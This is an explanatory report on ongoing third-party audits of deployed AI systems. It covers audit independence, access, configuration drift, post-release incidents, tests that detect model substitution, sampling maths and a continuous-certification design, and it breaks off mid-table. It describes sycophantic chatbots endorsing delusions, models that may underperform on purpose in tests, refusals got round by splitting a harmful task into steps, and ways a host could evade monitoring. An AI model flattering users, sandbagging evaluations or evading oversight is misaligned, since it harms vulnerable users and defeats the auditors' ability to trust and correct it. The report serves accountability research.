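# Ongoing third-party audits of deployed AI systems and the commercial incentives against them

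## What an ongoing third-party audit is, and who controls it

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of the company behind it checks the system or the company against stated claims or standards. An ongoing audit repeats or continues while people use the system, whether on a schedule, after set events or through automatic checks. Outside examiners have long done comparable work on company accounts, aircraft and food. In AI the practice is new and mostly voluntary, and the audited company usually controls the terms.

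The United States moved towards such audits in the autumn of 2026, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) described an agreement under which companies set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external review. The signatories added deadlines in December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards to be audited against, and it writes those standards itself.

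### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

Suppose a company makes and runs a chat assistant for phones. People ask it about medicine doses, tax forms and train times, and it can search the web and send email for them. The company has promised that the assistant will not give dangerous advice about doses.

An evaluation is a test of what the assistant can do or tends to do: a tester sends it a thousand questions about doses and counts the bad answers. Monitoring is the collection of data over time, such as complaints, error rates and reports of harm. Drug and device makers know the version that follows a product's release as post-market monitoring, and the provider of the product usually does it. An audit may draw on both, but it ends in a judgement that other people can rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a systematic, evidence-based process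 in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the chat assistant would therefore want to know who picked the thousand questions, whether the version in the test is the one on people's phones, and what the company did about the bad answers. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would be candidates for the work it proposes.)

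An audit also needs a standard to judge the system against. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI can learn from audits in other industries, recommends narrow questions based on existing law. For example, an auditor can determine whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, but has little to go on if asked only "Is there bias?"

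### Internal, commissioned and independent examiners

Auditors in other fields classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract examines it, such as a hospital that has bought the chat assistant and wants to know whether it meets the terms of the purchase. In a third-party audit, an outside body engaged for the purpose examines the product, usually against set standards.

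That scheme does not separate auditors the company pays from those with no ties to it. A consultancy hired by the company conventionally counts as a third party, even though it has a contract with the company and depends on it for its fee. Raji and colleagues reserve the word "external" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the company, such as regulators, academics, journalists and campaign groups. It therefore helps to distinguish internal examination by staff, commissioned examination by a firm the company pays, and independent examination by outsiders with no such ties. Usage is not settled, and conventional terminology does not count the work of journalists and academics as auditing, although they produced some of the best-known findings about faulty algorithms.

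Each kind of auditor has a weakness. A company's own staff know the product and can open any file, but their employer can overrule them, and they tend to look for the problems that worry customers and regulators. Makers of policing software, for example, attend to what police forces want, which may differ from what residents of the policed neighbourhoods want. Independent outsiders can investigate whatever they like but often have very little access. A commissioned firm may have more access, but on conditions its client sets.

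### What can change under the same name

The model, meaning the trained network that produces text, is one part of the deployed system behind the chat assistant. The rest is software and configuration. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions on how to behave, given to the model before the user types anything. Filters block certain questions and answers. A router may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. The system also includes the sources the assistant searches, the tools it can operate, its memory of earlier conversations, and the thresholds at which the company's monitoring raises an alarm.

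The company can change any of these at any time without renaming the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for what results, when an audit's findings go out of date, or were never complete, because the system around the model has changed. Suppose an auditor finds in March that the assistant handles questions about doses safely. In April the company loosens a filter that had annoyed nurses and connects a new search source. The model is the same, but the March finding may no longer hold. Routing rules can also differ between groups of users or times of day, so two people with the same app may not be using the same system.

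The model itself can also change quietly. Companies train models further after release, and evaluators have encountered providers that swapped in weaker or compressed versions without telling anyone when their servers were overloaded. Outsiders have few ways to detect this.

An AI system can be unsafe even if the model inside it behaves safely on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a plain conversation may still help carry it out when other software breaks the task into small steps and submits them one at a time. Strong controls can also keep a worrying model fairly safe. Testing only the model before launch therefore reveals less about the deployed system's safety than it appears to, which is the technical argument for auditing the system in use and repeating the audit. How often to repeat it, and how much confidence an audit of a given depth deserves, are separate design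 questions.

### Five decisions, and who makes them

Decisions made before testing begins determine much of an audit's value. The table shows how the main ones are usually made for the most capable AI systems, based on Brundage and colleagues' account of practice up to the end of 2025.

| Decision | Who usually makes it today | What turns on it for the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the audit | The company, because taking part is voluntary | Whether a demanding auditor gets the job |
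| Who pays | The company, philanthropic donors, or both; governments fund their own institutes | Whether the auditor can afford to lose the client |
| What it covers | A private contract, in which the company has most of the leverage | Whether the auditor looks at the email tool or only at the model |
| What the auditor may see | The company | Whether the auditor can read the complaints about doses |
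| What the public learns | The same contract, or the company's own announcement | Whether users hear about an unfavourable finding |

Regulators and the public rarely see these contracts. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the company has a reason to be tactful, because access to the next model depends on the company's goodwill.

A company can truthfully announce an outside audit after keeping most of the decisions about it for itself, as two audits of hiring software show. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's job assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped frame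 the questions for its own audit, which the auditors called a "cooperative audit". Neither case proves that the software was faulty. Raji and colleagues conclude that when a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from the company examining itself.

The White House accord leaves the first two decisions with the companies, which hire their own auditors, and the check on the companies is internal. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, described layers of review that begin inside the company and extend to outside auditors and evaluators, with boards of directors independently reviewing the auditors' reports. A board is a better reader of those reports than the product team, but it still answers to shareholders.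 In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, but Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

### What the auditor gets to see

The most limited level of access, called black-box access, lets an auditor type questions and read the replies, as any customer can. A direct software connection usually improves this access by letting the auditor send thousands of questions and vary the settings. An auditor of the chat assistant can find bad answers about doses this way, but often can't find out why they occur.

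Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the reasoning it writes before answering or the probabilities it assigned to other wordings. White-box access lets an auditor examine the whole network, both its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and its internal activity as it handles a question. The auditor can then begin to investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming in tests.

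Access to a company's records and staff is separate from access to the model. It covers training data, source code, incident reports, logs, minutes of the meetings at which managers approved a release, and interviews with the staff who were there. Brundage and colleagues also include versions of the model with the safeguards removed, which indicate the worst case if the safeguards fail. An auditor with full access to the weights but none to the records could establish that the assistant gives bad advice about doses without learning that the company had known for months.

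Most evaluators in 2025 had only black-box access. Some received a model before its launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and a few organisations, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, had somewhat deeper access. Evaluators lost some of their testing time because companies capped queries at very low levels or updated the model partway through a test, which spoiled the earlier results. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to a client briefing by the accounting and consulting firm EY. Such access helps with the launch decision, but evaluators cannot learn from it alone what happens to a chat assistant months after launch.

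Companies have also made legal demands of people who examine their products without permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that were scrutinising it. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access, because every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some privileged access to confidential material. The US standards agency NIST already tests commercial face recognition through a purpose-built connection, without obtaining the models themselves.

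Deeper access does not always improve an audit. An auditor checking whether the company catches abuse of the chat assistant should look like any other user, because special treatment would spoil the test. Similarly, in a study of 205 hospitals in England, patients found the wards cleaner in periods when inspections took place.

### Where the proposal came from

Proposals for a regular system of outside audits predate today's chat assistants. They grew out of work on algorithms in hiring, policing, lending and advertising, where outsiders had repeatedly found problems that official checks missed. For example, NIST tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after an outside study, *Gender Shades*, found such differences in commercial products. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times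 more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a three-part plan that Deborah Raji, a Berkeley doctoral student studying algorithmic accountability, presented at a Stanford conference that year. A national incident reporting system would collect complaints of harm, which would help auditors decide where to look first. An independent oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise the audits. Regulators would then secure access to company data for the certified auditors. At the time, auditors had no legal protection and sometimes faced lawsuits or criminal complaints. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was well placed to run much of this because it already had investigative powers and a database of incidents. In the chat assistant's case, a cluster of reports about bad dosing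 advice would trigger an audit, and the company could not choose which records the auditor saw.

*Outsider Oversight*, published in 2022 by Raji and three Stanford co-authors, supported the plan with evidence from finance, food, medicine and environmental regulation. It compared audit systems on five features: how the target and scope are settled, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. It modeled the oversight board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. The paper also proposed a public register of audit results, at least in summary, so that a company could not hide an unwelcome report. It argued for repeat assessments after release, because recurring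 audits had revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

The evidence borrowed from other fields has limits, several of which the authors acknowledge. Their survey was selective and mostly American. They reviewed each feature separately, although access may be of little use without independence. Some findings also suggest that easy fixes may not work. Compulsory rotation of auditors had mixed results, and people in poorer neighbourhoods complain less about city services, so a complaint-driven system could miss the people with most to lose. A nursing home or a set of accounts also changes more slowly than a chat assistant.

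### The claims to be tested

The argument for ongoing audits depends on three claims, any of which could be wrong. One is that serious faults appear after release in products that had passed their checks before launch. If this is rare, a good examination before launch would be enough, and the expense of repeated audits would be hard to justify.

Another is that companies have commercial reasons to avoid repeated outside scrutiny. This is open to question, because an audit can also win customers, satisfy insurers and help in court, and Brundage and colleagues count on such benefits to persuade companies to take part. Audits may be scarce mainly because they are new and there are few trained auditors, in which case much of the scarcity will ease with time.

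The last claim is that rules can change how companies and auditors behave by changing who pays for the audit, who selects the auditor, or whether buyers and governments demand an audit. If that claim is wrong, requiring companies to hire an auditor may produce many reports without adding much knowledge.

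## Observation of deployed systems: faults found after release

Some of the fullest evidence that faults get past pre-release checks comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of changes that passed their tests and then caused trouble in use. Outside researchers have added measurements of chatbots, of firms that host models for others, and of a warning system in American hospitals. In some cases the provider changed the system after testing it. In others the tests took place in a different setting from the one where the system was used, or people used the system for far longer than any tester had.

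### Updates that passed their tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch this before release.

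The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. Its early explanation is that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, caused the fault in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

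OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread complaints from users, some about answers that supported delusions. The fault lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

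A quarterly outside test would probably have missed this episode. Outsiders would also have struggled to time a test, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. An auditor who could read the testers' comments before the launch might have challenged the decision.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025 and took the company weeks to find. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic among its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong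 kind of server.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

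Claude Code had another bad spell the following spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three changes to the software around its models:

- On 4 March 2026 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to cut delays. It knew that this cost a little quality, and it reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
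- On 16 April it told the models to keep their answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

None of this affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send prompts to a model. An auditor who tested the same models through the API, as most outside evaluators do, would have found nothing wrong. Users of the tool noticed many problems. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

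Unauthorised changes happen too. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

### What counts as getting worse

Researchers had measured such changes before companies began publishing accounts of them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. One task was to identify the primes among 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

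The first version of the study used only 500 primes and produced the figures that made the news. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this showed a change in behaviour and was not evidence of lost ability. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 did the arithmetic; the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They also criticised the coding test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code and did not check whether the code was correct.

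The revised test supports much of the objection, since the June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. But the March version scored 84% on the balanced set, where always guessing "prime" would score 50%. The choice of numbers may explain the higher score. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, many of which are even or end in five, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30.

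For an audit, though, a change in behaviour is enough to cause problems, because a finding that the chat assistant gives safe advice about doses describes its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes matter in practice, since software built on a model may break when the model starts to answer differently.

Chen and colleagues compared versions with different labels, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger change under a single name. They used a language model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and scored ChatGPT's responses. In August 2025 an earlier project had put the same 14 opening prompts to ChatGPT-5 through the API and recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Providers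 offer each model at an address called an endpoint. The name of this one ends in "latest", and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can point such a name at updated versions. The model's behaviour had improved, but a report based on the August tests would have been badly out of date within two months, and its readers could not have told this from the endpoint's name.

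### Checking whether the model is the advertised one

Many businesses reach a model through a hosting company. When a developer publishes a model's weights, dozens of hosts may offer it. Each host can save money by compressing the model or quietly running a cheaper one, and customers see only the text it returns.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical check for whether a host is running the model it claims to run. The tester collects about ten answers to each of about 25 prompts from the host, collects as many from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the answers differ within each set and between the two. If the sets differ from each other more than chance would explain, the host is running something different. In simulations, the check detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial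 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Compression, hidden watermarks and mistakes in the settings can all produce a difference, so these results do not prove that the hosts were cheating, although some endpoints were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

Later work made continued monitoring cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its first token (a word or piece of a word) and looked for lasting shifts. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents per endpoint. The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. It had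 asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

This kind of monitoring depends on what providers choose to expose. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, supply the probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token check there. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need the probabilities. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. After even a very small change to the model, such a prompt starts to produce only one of them. Over 23 days the method detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a public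 notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

Neither method can tell an improvement from damage. They work as smoke alarms, and someone still has to go and look.

Outright substitution is easiest to catch when a reseller swaps one well-known model for another and the tester can compare the resold model with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found statistical differences between the original models and those sold through "shadow APIs", which resell access to famous models. One example was a service's supposed GPT-5. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares what models know and don't know. It detected all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

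A host trying to avoid detection could substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a host that does this for one request in ten. Such substitution is hard to detect because honest hosts also differ from one another, each choosing its own settings for randomness, repetition and system prompts. Once the researchers allowed for those differences, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues caught none of the 10% substitutions in samples of 200 short answers. The company's own test caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It failed completely in one of the other three, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that set-up was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer under ordinary user settings, which is a fairly plausible way to save money. The company's test also needs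 a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Tests in the wrong setting

Even an unchanged system can behave differently where people use it than where researchers test it. OpenAI offers API versions of its chat models so that researchers can study how ChatGPT behaves. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the API and the website match by having research assistants copy messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the API version looked better than the website version.

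An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction to API results. The study is small (56 conversations of 20 turns each), and its two human graders agreed only moderately. But the gap in GPT-4o is large, and almost all automated testing goes through the API because testing the website is slow and expensive.

Hospitals provide an older example, from a system that predicts and does not chat. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients from outside its development. As *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the results, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and so missed two in three. Only 12% of its alerts were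 right. Its AUC was 0.63, lower than earlier reports had suggested. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

The result also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of that first model found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good). Wong and colleagues' figure falls within this range.

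Epic has since replaced the model, and the second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff still received many false alerts. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. Hospitals often fail to do this before they start using such tools. Even a thorough central audit of the product would not show how well it performs on a particular ward.

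Results also depend on how testers count predictions. Many outside studies judge the sepsis model by one score per patient, such as the highest during the stay, but nurses and doctors receive predictions repeatedly and have to decide each time whether to act.

### Harm over months of use

Companies usually test chatbots on single questions or short exchanges, but some of the worst reported harms developed over much longer periods. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm, most of them involving ChatGPT models. People had used chatbots for a median of 12 months, most commonly for companionship. Almost half of the reports described the chatbot endorsing the person's delusions.

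These reports cannot establish that the chatbot caused the illness. They also give no rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar users were unharmed. Some reports came from relatives or other second-hand witnesses, and the researchers agreed only moderately on whether a given report described delusions.

The best-known individual case is a pending lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in California in 2025 over the death by suicide of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues call OpenAI's testing for this kind of behaviour woefully inadequate, but the legal filings they cite are one side's allegations.

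Experiments support the idea that conversation length matters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often on the website, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn, then less and less. ChatGPT-5 started low and did so more as the conversation went on, when a person in trouble is more likely to need it. A five-turn test would have ranked the two the wrong way round. Even the study's twenty turns are few compared with a year of daily use, and the researchers switched off the product's memory of earlier conversations.

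Newer models do better on some of these measures. *DelusionEval* (2026) compares how often models discourage self-harm when they continue conversations drawn from real transcripts. GPT-5.4 did so in 70.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 30.0%. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence in 51.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 7.2%. The improvement followed lawsuits and press coverage, so outside pressure may have contributed, although neither study can separate its effect from that of ordinary technical progress.

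### Who noticed first

Users detected much of what went wrong in the company incidents. They complained about GPT-4o within days and about Claude for weeks before Anthropic opened its investigation. No commissioned auditor appears in any of these accounts, so we cannot compare how quickly one would have found the faults. An auditor would have had to be testing GPT-4o for flattery on one particular weekend in April 2025 to find the fault before users did. Ongoing outside testing of Claude in August 2025 might have found the fault several weeks earlier, or it might have missed it, as Anthropic's own evaluations did despite having far better access.

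The sepsis model's failures are harder to notice. A doctor who sees a sick patient and no alert cannot easily tell that this happens two times in three. Someone has to collect the records and count. The same is true of a host that swaps one answer in ten, or a hiring tool that rejects good applicants who never learn why. Outside audits probably add most in cases like these, where the people affected cannot recognise the failure, and least where millions of customers can see it on their screens.

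No one knows how common such faults are, because companies choose which incidents to write up and researchers look where they expect to find faults. The closest figure to a rate comes from the 2025 monitoring study by Chauvin and colleagues, which found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. This figure includes changes of any kind, most of which may have been harmless, and the study used a deliberately high threshold for counting a change.

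### What outside sampling can detect

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the chat assistant has become worse at questions about medicine doses. In March it gave a dangerous answer to 1% of them, and by April the true rate has doubled to 2%. The auditor sends a random sample of questions in each month and compares the results. A common standard accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and demands an 80% chance of noticing the change if it is real (the power). The number of questions needed in each month is then approximately

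n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. If the rate goes from 0.01% to 0.02%, n is about 235,000.

Each sample contains about 23 failures before the change and 47 after it. The auditor needs to see a few dozen failures to be confident of a doubling, and when failures are a hundred times rarer, collecting that many takes a hundred times as many questions. If a pharmacist needs a minute to check each answer, each period requires about a week of work for the smaller sample and about two years of work for the larger one.

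Faults that affect only some of the traffic are harder to detect. If a routing error hits 0.8% of requests, as the first Claude bug did, and makes half of those answers dangerous, the overall rate of dangerous answers rises from 1% to about 1.4%. The auditor needs about 12,000 questions a month to detect that increase. Testing more often produces more false alarms, and a weekly comparison at a 5% significance level produces two or three a year.

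The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but turns within a conversation are not. If the failure builds up over a conversation, each conversation counts as roughly one observation, and the auditor needs 2,300 of them. Kirgis and colleagues had 56, which was enough to reveal very large differences between versions but far too few to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* makes a similar criticism of outside studies of drift, including theirs and that of Chen and colleagues. None of the studies it reviews reports the smallest change it could have detected, so a finding of "no change" would be hard to interpret.

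An auditor can use fewer questions by choosing them well. Complaints and incident reports may point to a type of question, such as doses for small children, on which the assistant fails one time in ten. Detecting a doubling of that failure rate takes only about 200 questions in each period, but the result applies only to that type of question. The auditor also has to know which type to test, and the complaints that would show this are usually in the company's files.

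## How a continuous audit would work

An auditor who can only query a system from outside will miss many rare faults and any that appear and disappear between tests. Brundage and colleagues published the most developed plan for a better audit in January 2026. In their design, auditors work partly inside the company, examine different things at different intervals, and issue certificates that lapse when the system changes.

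This is an engineering proposal without a track record. According to the proposal, auditing as it defines the term did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when outside assessments were still one-off. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described his institute's pilot audits as plans. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of them were also concepts or proposals.

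### Three schedules

Some parts of an AI company change every few years and others every few hours, so under the plan, auditors would examine each part on a schedule that matches how quickly it changes.

Once or twice a year, auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, how staff respond to incidents, how well the company guards its models, and whether employees feel able to raise concerns. After a release, a large training run or a serious incident, they would also check whether the company had followed its own controls and whether its decision was reasonable. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the system's answers, its settings and the ways people use it, and would alert the auditors when any of these moved outside the limits assumed in the audit.

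A lead auditor would bring in specialists and combine their results, because examining only one part can mislead people about the whole. A company may run dozens of models, and the best-known one may be the safest. Auditors could approve it without seeing a version with fewer safeguards built for one large customer. A company can also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen.

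### Certificates that lapse

An ordinary audit report describes a system on a certain date, and a company can keep displaying it long after the system has changed. Under the plan, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system. It would also define a material change, one large enough that the audit's conclusion may no longer hold. Companies would be expected to warn their auditors of changes in advance, and after a material change the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. A simpler version gives every certificate an expiry date.

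Other industries have similar rules. An organisation with an information security certificate must keep its controls working and fix weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies may update their products far more often than either kind of organisation does.

### One agent through a year

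Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-service agent on a large developer's model. The agent answers questions about orders and can refund up to $100 without a person's approval. This example extends the plan, which covers developers of the most capable models but not businesses that only build on them. According to the plan, an audit of such a business would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

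In January, an auditor examines the agent for three weeks. Testers pose as honest and dishonest customers and find that the agent pays out on 1% of false claims. They also read complaints the shop has received and ask who can switch the agent off. The auditor judges the results acceptable and issues a certificate that lists the conditions under which it holds: the model version, the agent's instructions, the $100 limit and the database the agent searches.

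In May, the developer replaces the model with a newer one under the same name. It posts a notice, but nobody at the shop reads it. Within hours, the auditor's automatic check detects a lasting shift in the model's output and raises an alert. The auditor confirms the version change and suspends the certificate. The agent keeps serving customers, because suspension withdraws only the auditor's assurance. The shop's managers decide whether to pause refunds, unless a contract or an insurance policy requires a valid certificate.

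The auditor then reruns only the January tests that a new model could affect. The new model agrees with customers more readily and pays out on 4% of false claims. (About 420 test claims in each round are enough to detect a rise of that size, according to the sampling formula in the previous section.) The shop lowers the limit to $20 and makes the agent check delivery records first. The auditor retests the agent and issues a new certificate with new conditions.

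A second alert comes in September, but the developer has only moved the model to different servers. A day of tests shows no change in the refunds, so the certificate remains valid. At the annual review in January, the auditor asks why the shop hadn't known about the May update until the auditor reported it, and learns that no one at the shop had been assigned to read the developer's notices.

### How long a fault would last

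With yearly audits alone, the fault in May would have lasted at least until January. The average delay depends on how often audits happen and how likely each is to find the fault.

Suppose an audit takes place every T months, a fault starts at a random time between two audits, and each audit has a probability d of detecting it. The wait for the next audit averages T/2. It takes 1/d audits on average to detect the fault, so after the first there are on average 1/d − 1 more, each T months after the last. The average delay is therefore

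T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If d is 0.5, the average delay is 18 months for yearly audits and 4.5 months for quarterly ones. The table gives the delay in months for other cases.

| Chance that each audit detects the fault | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 18 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Auditing more often cannot fully make up for poor sensitivity, nor can better sensitivity fully make up for infrequent audits. A monthly check that detects a fault one time in ten takes longer on average to find it than a yearly audit that detects it nine times in ten. But even a perfect yearly audit leaves a fault undetected for six months on average. This is a good reason to combine frequent light checks with occasional deep ones, as the plan does.

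The formula assumes that the audits are independent, so each has the same chance of detecting a fault regardless of earlier results. Audits that reuse the same questions don't meet this assumption. If the tests always detect half of all faults and never detect the other half, the average value of d is still 0.5, but yearly audits would find the detectable faults after six months on average and would never find the rest.

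It also assumes that a fault lasts until an audit finds it. The first Claude routing bug of August 2025 lasted about a month, so a one-day audit each quarter would have had about a one in three chance of falling in that month. For the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which lasted less than a week, the chance would have been below one in twelve.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels," so readers of a report can tell a few weeks of testing from years of inspection.

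| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with some filters switched off; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
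| 2. Moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; incident records; interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
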